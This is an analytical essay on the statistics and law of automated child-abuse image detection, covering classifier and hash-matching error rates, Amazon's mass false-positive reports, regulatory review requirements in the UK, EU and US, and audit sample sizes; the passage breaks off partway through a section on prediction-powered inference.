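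A classifier's score may be badly wrong in either direction when an image looks unlike anything in its training set, such as one from an AI image generator released after training. The reviewer can't tell this from the score, which looks ordinary. Classifiers do find new abuse, however. Thorn reports that one flag from its classifier at Flickr, a photo-sharing site, led to 2,000 previously unknown abuse images and the rescue of a child.

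### A million images a day

Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 images a day, of which 100 are abusive. It can run its classifier at either of two thresholds, and one reviewer opens each flagged image once, taking ten seconds:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Abusive images flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Harmless images flagged | 1,000 | 100 |
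| Total viewings | 1,090 | 180 |
| Precision | 8% | 44% |
| Abusive images missed | 10 | 20 |
| Reviewing time | 3 hours | 30 minutes |

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds excellent, but the harmless images outnumber the abusive ones by about 10,000 to one, and 0.1% of nearly a million is 1,000. In general,

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)),

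where prevalence is the share of all images that are abusive.

The stricter threshold saves reviewers 910 viewings a day. Of these, 900 would have been of harmless pictures, many of them strangers' private photographs, and ten would have been of abuse that the tool now misses. The stricter threshold therefore saves a lot of time and protects users' privacy, but does little to reduce reviewers' exposure to abuse. It would also increase the number of abusive images the service misses each year from 3,650 to 7,300. The looser threshold requires 90 extra viewings of harmless pictures for each additional abusive image it finds.

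On many services, abusive images are probably much rarer than one in 10,000. The CSAM that Microsoft identified in 2024 was about one item in 370,000, not counting what its tools missed. At that rate, a million images would include fewer than three abusive ones, and only about one flag in 400 would be correct at the looser threshold.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse. The Commission's report states that Thorn's classifier can run at 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only if roughly one image in ten is abusive, which might be the case on a suspect's hard drive but not on an ordinary photo service. If 100 images in a million were abusive and the classifier had 90% recall, 99% precision would mean less than one false positive per million images.

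### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

The same arithmetic applies to hash matching. Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web that it wanted to use to train AI models. It removed all 1,098,047 flagged items from the training data and reported them to NCMEC before people reviewed them. Reviewers later confirmed 4,376, and Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports (99.60%) as false positives. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* adds that the reports contained no information anyone could act on. Amazon later supplied web addresses for the confirmed items where it had them.

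The evidence suggests that Amazon used perceptual hashing with a loose threshold. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) describes a scan for "known CSAM", and NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that the tool compared content with a database of known material. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company intentionally used "an over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Exact hashes have no threshold to loosen, so Amazon probably accepted matches between images that were only roughly alike. However, Amazon has not named the algorithm, the hash list or the threshold. Wrong entries on the list may also have caused false matches, and Amazon may have used another tool as well.

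The scan's false-positive rate was low. If "billions" means at least two billion items, Amazon wrongly flagged at most about 0.055% of the harmless ones, a lower rate than that of the looser setting in the million-image example. But at most about one item in 450,000 was confirmed CSAM, so false matches far outnumbered real ones.

A loose threshold was a sensible choice for cleaning training data. Discarding a million harmless items out of billions barely shrinks the dataset, and training a model on images of abuse is a serious matter. The mistake was to send the same flags to NCMEC before anyone had checked them. By contrast, Amazon's photo-storage service, Amazon Photos, uses Thorn's software to find matches and has reviewers verify them. In 2025 it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts.

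Checking first would have taken a lot of work at that threshold. If people opened every item from the training data once, the review took 1,098,047 viewings. At ten seconds each, that is about 76 working weeks for one person. Amazon hasn't explained how it did the review, and grouping identical files could have reduced the number considerably. A tighter threshold would have spared reviewers most of this work, and Amazon says it has since added filters that substantially reduce false positives.

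Google's reviewers reject only about one in 200 hash matches, so the case does not show that hash matching is generally unreliable. But its reputation for reliability comes from systems with strict thresholds and carefully checked lists, and a tool can search for "known CSAM" without either. Someone who receives a report of a match needs to know which algorithm produced the match, how close it was and whether a person has looked at the image.

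### What providers tell the European Commission

The EU regulation that permits messaging services to scan for abuse also requires them to report their errors. Five companies sent the European Commission data for 2023 and 2024, and they did not all measure the same thing:

| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm |
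| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data to calculate a rate |

None of these figures is a false-positive rate like the one in the million-image example, because calculating that rate would require the number of harmless items each company scanned. The figures also don't measure missed abuse.

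Google's numbers are the most useful because they directly show how often reviewers disagreed with a hash match, though they include only 28 errors in two years. Yubo, a social app, gives the only figures for detecting new material. Yubo's figures combine new CSAM with grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust to abuse them, so they don't give an error rate for an image classifier.

Meta's error percentages are probably too low because its method counts a decision as correct if the user didn't appeal. In 2024, users appealed about 76,900 of its 1.5 million decisions, and Meta reversed about 2.3% of the appealed decisions.

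An error rate based on appeals can be far from accurate. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) reports an error rate of 0% for LinkedIn in the second half of 2021 because nobody appealed. In the same period, LinkedIn's staff reviewed 75 files as potential CSAM and confirmed only 31.

Microsoft reported reversing its initial decisions on 34 items but could not calculate a reversal rate. The second report still concludes that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm the material that tools flag. Only Google and Yubo supplied figures directly relevant to that claim, and Yubo's moderators took no action on one in five flagged cases in 2023.

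### Why the German 48% is not an error rate

A much higher figure comes from Germany. *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), from the federal criminal police (BKA), records 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. The BKA judged 106,353 of them relevant under German criminal law and the other 99,375, or 48%, not relevant. That 48% is not necessarily the error rate of the detection tools.

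The BKA, however, decides whether a report describes a possible crime in Germany, while a detector estimates whether an image is abusive or matches a known one. A tool can therefore correctly flag an image that breaks a platform's rules or US law but not German law. Sweden also told the Commission that some of the reports it receives don't involve crimes under Swedish law.

The unit also differs, because the BKA counts reports rather than files. Some reports contain a conversation and no images. Others may be relevant because of one file even though another is a false positive, so the 52% of reports that the BKA judged relevant can also include detector errors. Some reports start with a user's complaint rather than a detector.

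To calculate an error rate from these reports, someone would have to separate those that began with an automated flag, record which tool produced each flag, and check each flagged file against the definition the tool was meant to apply. The BKA's figure is still relevant to workload, because BKA staff go through the reports looking for leads, and nearly half of the reports they received in 2024 gave them no German crime to investigate.

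## Which automated decisions a person must look at

A platform that reports flags without opening them leaves police and hotlines to sort out its mistakes. A platform that opens every flag exposes its reviewers to a great deal of abuse, often just to confirm what somebody has already established. A viewing is worth its cost when the verdict could change what happens to the image, the uploader or a child, and when nobody has answered the same question before. On that test, a reasonable routing procedure looks like this:

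| Output | What the service does first | What a person opens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match to a verified hash | Removes and reports the image | A small sample, afterwards |
| Close perceptual match | Removes and reports the image | A larger sample, afterwards |
| Loose perceptual match | Hides the image | Every image, before any report |
| Classifier flag on a new image | Hides the image | Every image, before any report |
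| User appeal | Gives the case to a person | The image, if the dispute is about what it shows |

### The reasons for each route

When a file exactly matches a verified hash, a qualified person has already judged that file abusive. Opening it would almost certainly expose a reviewer to abuse just to repeat that judgement. A service might still want to check because the earlier judgement may have been wrong, or correct only under another country's law. If it doubts a hash, it can open one copy of the file and apply the verdict to the rest, since the copies are identical. Some lists also record a category for each hash, such as the child's apparent age group and the kind of act, so a service can check only the categories where laws differ.

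An upload flagged by a perceptual match may not be the listed image. The closer the two hashes are, the less likely a reviewer is to find an error by opening the upload. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 matches. Of the 900 closest, 895 show abuse; of the 100 loosest, only 20 do. If reviewers open all 1,000, they see abuse 915 times and find 85 errors. If they open only the 100 loosest, they see abuse 20 times and still find 80 of the errors. Sparing them the other 895 viewings of abuse means that five errors go into reports unless a sample or an appeal catches them.

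The service can run automated checks before asking a person to look at a picture. A second hashing algorithm may separate pictures that the first one confused, and if the service groups identical uploads, a reviewer needs to view only one from each group. The service shouldn't apply the reviewer's decision to pictures that only look similar, because that would repeat the hashing tool's mistake of treating similar pictures as the same.

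Human review matters most for flagged images that nobody has judged before, because the child may still be in danger and the image's hash may be added to a shared list. A correct flag exposes the reviewer to abuse, and a wrong one may show a stranger a family's private photograph. There is still no good substitute for having a person look, since a second classifier trained on similar images is likely to make similar mistakes. Hiding each image until someone opens it limits the harm if the flag is right. If the classifier's precision is low, most of the hidden images will be harmless, so reviewers need to be able to get through them quickly.

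An appeal may include information the tool never had, for example that a parent took the photograph for a doctor. Running the same tool again would return the same result, so a person should decide. That person doesn't always need to open the picture. If the uploader says someone else had taken over the account, login records matter more than the image. If the dispute is about what the image shows, somebody has to look at it, preferably not the reviewer who made the first decision. For an exact match, the service can ask the organisation that listed the hash to recheck its copy.

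### Borrowing an earlier judgement

A 2023 study by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory shows how much an investigator can learn without opening any images. Thiel checked whether LAION-5B, a public list of web addresses and captions for nearly six billion images, linked to CSAM. Developers had used the list to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Looking through the images would have meant viewing illegal material, and there were far too many of them.

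Each LAION entry already had a score for how likely it was to be unsafe, and Thiel used those scores to narrow the search. He then submitted image addresses to PhotoDNA, which compared the pictures with hashes of known CSAM. He used the matches to find other entries with similar embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of what an image contains. This could find abusive images that were not on any hash list. Finally, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts examine such material as part of their work, confirmed what it could, and the Stanford researchers did not view any of the abusive images.

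The search produced 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The other 2,218 should not be counted as false positives, because unconfirmed images have not necessarily been checked and cleared. The method would also have missed abuse that the safety scores marked as harmless, and images that had gone offline. The 1,008 confirmed entries are therefore best read as a minimum.

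This method still required people to view images. Analysts had viewed the known ones earlier, when they built the hash lists, and outside analysts had to judge any new ones. But the researchers didn't have to view any themselves, and the new images went to people with the training and authority to view them. Someone auditing a commercial classifier could use the same arrangement. However, an audit that relied on hash matches alone would reveal little about how the classifier handles new images, which are the main reason to have a classifier.

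### Britain's "appropriate proportion"

Ofcom, the British regulator, accepts that people need not open every match, but it has not fixed how many they should open. Its most detailed account is the *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026), which covers hash matching for intimate pictures shared without consent. Ofcom published the draft in May and intended to finalise it when issuing the related code. Ofcom wants human moderators to assess "an appropriate proportion" of what the tool detects, both for moderation (decision review) and for quality assurance (quality review).

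For moderation, a provider should consider how far it can trust the tool. More human review is likely to be appropriate if the provider has set perceptual matching to catch as much as possible, or if it uses hashes that nobody has verified. The provider should also consider the harm to people in the pictures and to those who come across them. If the tool is reliable and waiting for a reviewer would delay removal, Ofcom suggests that having people review a lower proportion of content may be right. The provider also has to weigh how a mistake would affect the uploader, who might lose access to the service or income from advertising and subscriptions, and how quickly it could correct the mistake.

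For quality assurance, people reassess a sample of detected items and of the decisions that machines or other people made about them. Providers should do more of this when they have less confidence in the system or when results are unexpected. Ofcom adds that proper quality assurance will probably include some content that the tool did not detect, such as user-reported images, so that providers learn about misses too.

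Ofcom's guidance doesn't give a percentage, a minimum sample or a formula, and it doesn't explain why. There is a good case for leaving the number out, because under a 5% rule a service with 200 matches would review ten, too few to measure much, and a service with two million would review 100,000, far more than it needs. But without a number, two providers with identical tools could review 1% and 50% of their matches and both call the proportion appropriate. In *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*, the internet-law blogger Smith (2025) raised a related objection to the regulator's wider plans for automated detection. He argued that Ofcom had described a qualitative process without concrete parameters, whereas human rights law requires clarity and certainty.

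More surprisingly, Ofcom never mentions how viewing intimate images for a living affects reviewers. It does mention harm to people who encounter such images, but its example is about delay in taking an image down. A provider that followed only the listed factors would have little reason, apart from cost and delay, to limit how often reviewers view these images.

The code is more specific about hash matches for intimate images. In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), Ofcom asks providers to use a hash database at least as good as StopNCII.org, the leading one. People who fear that someone will share their intimate pictures create StopNCII's hashes on their own devices, and the pictures never leave those devices. This protects their privacy, but it means nobody at the database has checked what the hashes represent.

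Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) calls for a review the first time an upload matches an unverified hash. The provider may remove further matches without review if it has enough confidence in the tool. If the provider changes its perceptual matching settings, the next match counts as a first match again. A picture that 500 people upload could therefore need only one viewing. It might not need any, because the guidance allows automated technology to determine whether a picture is intimate.

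A reviewer can see that an image is intimate, but usually can't tell, even by looking carefully, whether the person in it agreed to its publication. The fact that someone submitted the image's hash may be better evidence about consent than anything in the image.

In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put the intimate-image measures in place. The measures in these codes are recommendations, and the UK government notes that a provider may use alternatives if it can show they work equally well. A provider that follows all the relevant measures counts as having met its legal duties.

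For known CSAM, Ofcom recommends that providers first review the matches most likely to be false positives, as in the example of the 1,000 matches. Providers should record what proportion of matches they plan to review and how they chose it, and keep counts of reviews and false positives. When they set the policy, they should also consider how important it is to avoid sending false positives to the National Crime Agency, which handles serious crime in Britain.

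Reviewing the most likely errors first spares reviewers from seeing a lot of abusive material, but it makes the overall error rate look too high. In the example, a provider that opened only the loose matches would find that 80% of them were wrong, although only 8.5% of all 1,000 matches were. To measure precision, it would also need to review a random sample that included close matches.

### New British codes for new images

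The online safety minister told Parliament on 16 November that Ofcom's next set of codes would recommend automated detection of CSAM that nobody has previously identified (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The set includes a separate code on "unknown content", according to the government's culture department (DCMS, 2026, *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice*). It also extends hash matching to terrorist material and, for known CSAM, to pornography sites.

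These measures can't apply before mid-January 2027, because either House of Parliament has 40 days to object and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes. By law, Ofcom must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias a technology is before recommending it. Murray did not tell Parliament how accurate a classifier would have to be or what share of its flags people should check.

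Those details will matter more for new images than for known ones. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) promotes hash matching partly because a platform can remove a match "without anyone having to see it first". New images lack this advantage because nobody has judged them yet. In the earlier example of a service with a million uploads a day, the looser classifier setting produced 1,090 daily flags. If many services start using classifiers, either their reviewers will open far more images or hotlines will receive far more unchecked reports.

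Murray describes a measure in the codes that protects children from suspected illegal content in their recommendation feeds while the provider assesses it. This could make it easier to limit how much each reviewer views in a day, because an image that has stopped spreading can wait a little longer for review.

### The European Union

The EU's interim regulation, which from 2021 allowed messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse, distinguished more clearly between known and new material. A provider could report a match to known CSAM without anyone viewing it, but a person had to confirm newly detected material before the provider reported it to police or a hotline. Providers also had to limit errors as far as possible, correct them without delay and ensure human oversight of the scanning.

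The regulation lapsed on 3 April 2026, ending both the duty of human confirmation and the exemption from EU confidentiality rules that had allowed messaging services to scan. A permanent law, the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, is meant to replace it. That law had still not passed when the British hotline IWF launched an undated petition urging EU lawmakers to adopt it as negotiations resumed in Brussels.

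The Digital Services Act, which applies to social networks and other platforms that publish users' posts, is a separate law and is still in force. It doesn't require a person to open an image before the platform removes it, and most of its safeguards apply after the decision. The platform must tell the user whether it used automation. The user then has at least six months to complain for free, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which can't be made by automated means alone. Staff can supervise without opening the image. For example, a reviewer could settle a dispute about a stolen account by checking the account's records.

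The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year. Small companies are largely exempt from both the complaint and reporting rules. The Act doesn't define "error rate", and companies measured it differently in their reports under the interim regulation. A useful figure would come with the number of items that people opened and an explanation of how the platform chose them.

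### Why American platforms have a reason to look

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If someone at a platform has already opened a file, police can usually open it without a warrant, as long as they don't look further than the platform did. Courts disagree about whether a hash match is enough when no one at the platform has opened the file.

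In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system had matched four of Wilson's email attachments to images that Google staff had judged to be CSAM. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments, but an investigator did, without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that this violated the Fourth Amendment. Google's label gave only a broad category, and the investigator learned much more by looking at the images. The court also held that a Google employee having once seen someone else's copy did not affect Wilson's rights over his own files.

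An earlier judgement may therefore be enough to justify removing an image but not a police search. Two other appeals courts had already taken the opposite view. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that opening a matched file merely confirmed what the hash had shown. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit accepted that a match made the file's contents virtually certain. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that a hash match did not entitle police to open a file without a warrant, but it still let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

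Hotline analysts can face the same restriction. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC as part of the government for this purpose, although it is formally a private nonprofit. A platform that opens a file and ticks "File Viewed by Company" can therefore prevent a delay for both NCMEC and the police.

Many platforms still report hash matches without opening the files. US law requires platforms to report CSAM that they know about, but not to search for it. If a law forced them to search, courts might treat the platforms as agents of the government and exclude the evidence they found.

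If the platform doesn't look at a matched file, police can apply for a warrant. A hash match is strong grounds for one, but applying takes time from officers who already have too many reports. The platform can reduce that burden without opening every file. If a report contains 40 matched files, a reviewer could open one and mark only that file as viewed. Police could look at it immediately and use it to support a warrant for the other 39. The reviewer wouldn't have to see those, although an investigator might still have to later.

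The 2025 version of the STOP CSAM Act, which passed out of committee in Congress, would give platforms another reason to have people look at images. It would require platforms to indicate whether software had created or altered a reported image, if that information was reasonably available. A platform that knowingly left it out could face a penalty of $50,000 to $250,000. In Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, warns that this would encourage platforms to make moderators study traumatic images for longer. One company told her and a colleague that its staff still decided manually whether CSAM was AI-generated. Platforms could identify known AI-generated images using existing hash lists. For many new images, a reviewer would have to look closely, and if they mistook a real photograph for an AI image, police might give the child's case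 a lower priority.

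## How many images an audit has to open

How many of its close matches a service needs to open depends on what the audit is for. To estimate how often a tool or a hash list is wrong, reviewers usually need to open a few hundred or a few thousand images, even if the tool has flagged millions. To correct every mistake, they have to open every flagged image, because a sample would miss the mistakes in the rest.

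Amazon's scan of its AI training data illustrates the difference. If reviewers had opened 100 of the 1.1 million flagged files at random before the company sent its reports to NCMEC, they would have had a 94% chance of finding at most one abusive file, because only 0.4% of the files were CSAM. That result would have shown with 95% confidence that the scan's precision was below 5%, which is reason enough to stop and change the threshold. But the reviewers would have left nearly all of the 4,376 abusive files unidentified.

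### The full count of NCMEC's hash list

In 2023 NCMEC had Concentrix, an outsourcing company, recheck the files behind its hash list. NCMEC hoped the result would persuade more companies to use the list, according to its *Helping Child Survivors* (2024). Concentrix donated the work, valued at $300,000. Concentrix (2024) reports in its attestation letter that it hired and trained nine moderators, who worked at an NCMEC office in Rochester, New York, from 16 October to 8 December. They checked 325,885 unique videos and 213,037 unique images, 538,922 files in all. Each file had two independent reviews against the definition of child pornography in US federal law.

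The moderators found 59 exceptions, an error rate of about 0.011%. Fifty files did not meet the definition, and five were cartoons or anime. Two videos were damaged and would not play. In the last two files, the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 from the list within five business days.

Reviewing 538,922 files twice takes 1,077,844 viewings, or roughly 120,000 for each of the nine moderators. This assumes that the moderators opened every file separately for each review, that all nine stayed to the end and shared the work equally, and that nobody took an extra look to settle a disagreement. Moderators spent 40% to 65% of their week reviewing, which comes to between 128 and 208 hours each in total if they worked 40-hour weeks. At that rate, each would have made about 3,000 viewings per working day and spent four to six seconds on each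 one, even though 60% of the files were videos. The moderators may have judged many videos from a few stills, but Concentrix gives no details.

Finding each exception therefore took about 18,000 viewings, almost all of them of abuse. NCMEC's staff had already viewed every file at least three times. The moderators may also have missed some wrong entries, because they knew they were checking a list of CSAM and may have been more inclined to agree with it.

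Finding every mistake is still easier to justify for a hash list than for one service's flags, because a single wrong entry can flag the same harmless picture at dozens of companies. But a full check is hard to repeat as the list grows. The list held 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. With one file per hash, reviewing each file twice would take over 24 million viewings, or eight weeks' work for about 200 people at the same pace.

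Auditors could instead start with the images most likely to be misclassified. IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Inspection Report 2022* (2022), written by an outside team led by a retired High Court judge, notes that prepubescent children are usually obvious but that a 14-year-old can easily look 18. If a hash list records each child's apparent age, auditors could recheck only the images of adolescents. Concentrix did not publish the apparent ages in the 50 files it rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them this approach would have caught.

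### What a sample would have shown

If one file in 1,000 on a list is wrong, the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen files are all correct is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or just under 5%. An auditor who opens 3,000 random files and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when an audit finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is three divided by the number of files opened. It takes 300 files with no errors to show a rate below 1%, and 30,000 to show one below 0.01%, almost regardless of the length of the list.

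At the pace of the Concentrix audit, one moderator could have opened a sample of 3,000 files in a day. At the error rate the audit found, the sample would have had a 72% chance of containing none of the 59 exceptions. A single exception would have raised the upper limit to about 0.16%, and the list would have failed a 0.1% test. An auditor who wants to allow for one error would need to open about 4,750 files, which would have given this list a 90% chance of passing.

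A figure of "at least 99.9% correct" would probably have shown companies that the list was reliable nearly as well as the published 99.99%. The sample would have required less than 1% of the viewings, but it would almost certainly have left most or all of the 59 wrong entries in place.

The IWF, the British hotline, relies on samples for much of its checking. It assessed 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*, so rechecking all of one year's work would require an audit about as large as the Concentrix audit. IWF's *Audits and inspections* explains that quality officers review daily samples of the analysts' assessments and an outside team inspects the hotline every two years. The 2022 inspection lasted two days. The inspectors were satisfied with the consistency of the decisions, but they did not publish the number of images they checked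 or an error rate, so their verdict can't be compared with a statistical estimate.

The inspectors mention that the IWF's internal quality reviewers intervened in 8% to 10% of cases, mostly over technical points. This is far above Concentrix's 0.011%, but the figures measure different things. IWF analysts also grade the severity of each image, which gives reviewers more to disagree about than a yes-or-no question.

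### The sample size for precision

A service whose reviewers don't open every flag can estimate its precision from a random sample of flagged images. The number to open is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the precision the auditor expects, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. At the stricter threshold in the earlier example, which flagged 180 images a day, precision was 44%. The formula then gives these sample sizes:

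| Margin of error | Viewings | Viewings of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 95 | 42 |
| ± 5 points | 380 | 169 |
| ± 2.5 points | 1,520 | 675 |
| ± 1 point | 9,490 | 4,220 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the viewings, so an auditor should ask what decision the result will affect. If the service would change its threshold only when precision fell below 30%, an estimate of 44%, give or take ten points, is enough to keep the threshold as it is. Another 285 viewings, including 127 of abuse, would narrow the margin without changing the decision.

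The auditor has to guess p in advance, but a bad guess matters little, because the formula never gives more than 385 viewings for a margin of five points. The number is slightly lower for a fixed batch, such as the example's month of 5,400 flags, where about 355 viewings would be enough for the same margin. Separate estimates require many more viewings. A service that wants to know its precision to within five points in each of ten countries needs up to ten samples of this size.

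### Looking for what the tool missed

Recall is harder to estimate, because the harmful images a classifier misses are among those nobody has opened. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) demonstrate the difficulty in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, using 1.7 million online comments that people had already labelled, about 100,000 of them as toxic. A simple keyword filter classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly, mainly because most were harmless and it left them up. It caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic.

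Wei and colleagues wanted to estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, which by the formula above would take a random sample of about 2,250 comments, some 92 of them toxic. At the looser threshold in the example of a million daily uploads, the image tool leaves one abusive image among every 100,000 it doesn't flag. To estimate that rate to within a fifth, people would have to open about 9.6 million random unflagged images, about 96 of them abusive. The auditor needs nearly the same number of harmful items in both cases, but has to open far more harmless ones to find them.

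A random sample of 3,000 would be almost worthless here, because there is a 97% chance that it would contain no abusive images. The auditor could then conclude only that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged images were abusive. With a million images a day, that allows for up to 1,000 missed images, while the tool catches only 90, so its recall could be anywhere above about 8%.

Auditors therefore have to look where misses are likeliest. They take a large share of the images that users reported or that scored just below the threshold, and a small share of everything else. Then they reweight the results, so that each abusive image they find counts for as many images as it represents. Suppose that a month's 30 million unflagged images include 300 abusive ones, and that auditors open 3,000:

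| Group | Images | Abusive | Opened | Abusive images found | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by users or just below the threshold | 20,000 | 200 | 2,000 | About 20 | 10 |
| Everything else | 29,980,000 | 100 | 1,000 | Almost certainly none | 29,980 |

The 20 abusive images represent an estimated 200 misses. Over the month the tool flagged 2,700 abusive images, so the auditor would estimate a recall of 93%. The true recall is 90%. The estimate is too high because the sample almost never includes any of the 100 abusive images that scored low and that nobody reported. If it does include one, that image counts as nearly 30,000 misses and the estimated recall falls to 8%. Averaged over very many audits, the estimated number of misses would match the true number, but any one audit is likely to underestimate it. I would treat the result as a good measure of near misses but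 only a minimum for misses overall.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates what it calls prevalence, the share of all views that went to posts breaking a given rule. Pinterest draws weighted samples every day, in which a post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. A small constant keeps every post's chance above zero. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples weighted by views alone.

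The weighting saves reviewers time, but it may not reduce their exposure much. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, adding the risk score raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the margin of error about 46% narrower. An auditor would therefore need only about 29% as many posts to reach the original margin. Because the share of violations would be nearly four times as high, the auditor would see far fewer harmless posts but about 10% more violating ones. When the researchers made selection depend much more steeply on the score, the margin became almost three times as wide, because a few posts that were unlikely to be selected carried very large weights.

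Simpler designs divide the items into bands by score and sample each band separately (stratified sampling). Wei and colleagues found that this could reduce the number of labels needed in their test by up to half. A poor classifier makes the bands less useful but doesn't bias the estimate, since people still make the final judgements. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a similar test on interview notes, few of which concerned wages. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, but that of the precision estimate only from 0.045 to 0.036. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) favours giving each item its own chance of selection, as Pinterest does, over sampling in bands.

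All of these methods intrude on users' privacy. In the monthly example, 2,980 of the 3,000 images that people open are harmless, and the tool had flagged none of them. The intrusion matters more in cloud storage or private messages than on a site where most posts are public, because strangers would be opening private photographs whose owners had done nothing to prompt it. Auditors can reduce the intrusion by starting with user reports, which reviewers often open anyway. They can also run the tool on a collection that police or a hotline has already judged. This requires no new viewing, but it measures recall on older material, which may be easier to detect than what the service is missing now.

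### Stopping early

An auditor who doesn't know how bad the results will be might want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary 95% interval isn't reliable if the auditor recalculates it after every image and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. A confidence sequence solves this problem with a series of wider intervals, built so that there is a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. *RiLACS* (2021) applies the idea to election audits, in which officials inspect ballots until they have strong evidence for the reported result.

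An auditor can build a confidence sequence by imagining gamblers who bet against each possible error rate. For each rate, one gambler bets that the true rate is higher and another bets that it is lower. If the rate is correct, the bets are fair, and each gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever turning £1 into £40. When either gambler reaches £40, the auditor rules out that rate. The remaining rates form the interval, and the two 1-in-40 risks add up to the permitted 5% chance of ruling out the true rate.

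Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested this approach on 33,403 species labels from a Kenyan wildlife project. They wanted to know the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, at 95.5% confidence:

| Method | Labels checked | Can stop at any time? |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' method | 603 (median) | Yes |
| Older confidence sequence | 4,021 (median) | Yes |
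| Fixed sample, usual approximation | 1,481 | No |
| Fixed sample, strict guarantee | 4,154 | No |

Being able to stop early does not by itself reduce the number of checks. The older confidence sequence needed nearly three times as many checks as the usual fixed sample, although the fixed sample had the advantage of using the true variance. Lin and colleagues did better partly because their method learns which groups of labels are most uncertain and sends more labels from those groups to the expert. In their data, corrections clustered by camera station. Image flags may cluster similarly, for example by the hash they matched, but nobody has shown that the method would reduce checks by as much in an audit of CSAM flags.

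Early stopping is most useful when the auditor can't predict the result, or when a very bad result would lead to immediate action. If the auditor already knows roughly what to expect and needs a set margin of error, a fixed sample will often require fewer viewings.

### Opening one image from each group

Grouping copies and near-copies reduces the number of images reviewers must view in an audit too. In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) worked with a Dutch police system that uses perceptual hashes to group similar files. Reviewers judged 2,031 items, which corresponded to 2,513 file entries in the results, so grouping saved each reviewer 482 viewings, or 19%. The saving could be greater on a large platform, since fewer than half of the images companies reported to NCMEC in 2025 were unique.

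Wrongly grouped images are a serious problem when one verdict decides what happens to several users' accounts, but an audit can tolerate a few of them. The auditor can open a second image from some groups to see how often groups are mixed.

When an audit groups copies of the same picture, the precision it reports depends on whether it counts uploads or distinct pictures. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 uploads, of which 400 are copies of one harmless joke picture and the other 600 are all different, 500 of them abusive. Precision is 50% by upload, which reflects what happens to users, and 83% by distinct picture, which reflects how often the tool is right when it flags a new picture. Reviewers need to open at most 601 images to calculate either figure, provided that the service records how many uploads belong to each group.

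### Letting a second model do most of the labelling

A second model could label every flagged image without anyone opening it, but its mistakes would then distort the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how a small human sample can correct for this. Write 1 for an abusive image and 0 for a harmless one. The estimate is

estimated precision = average of the model's labels on N images − average of (model's label − person's label) on n other images.

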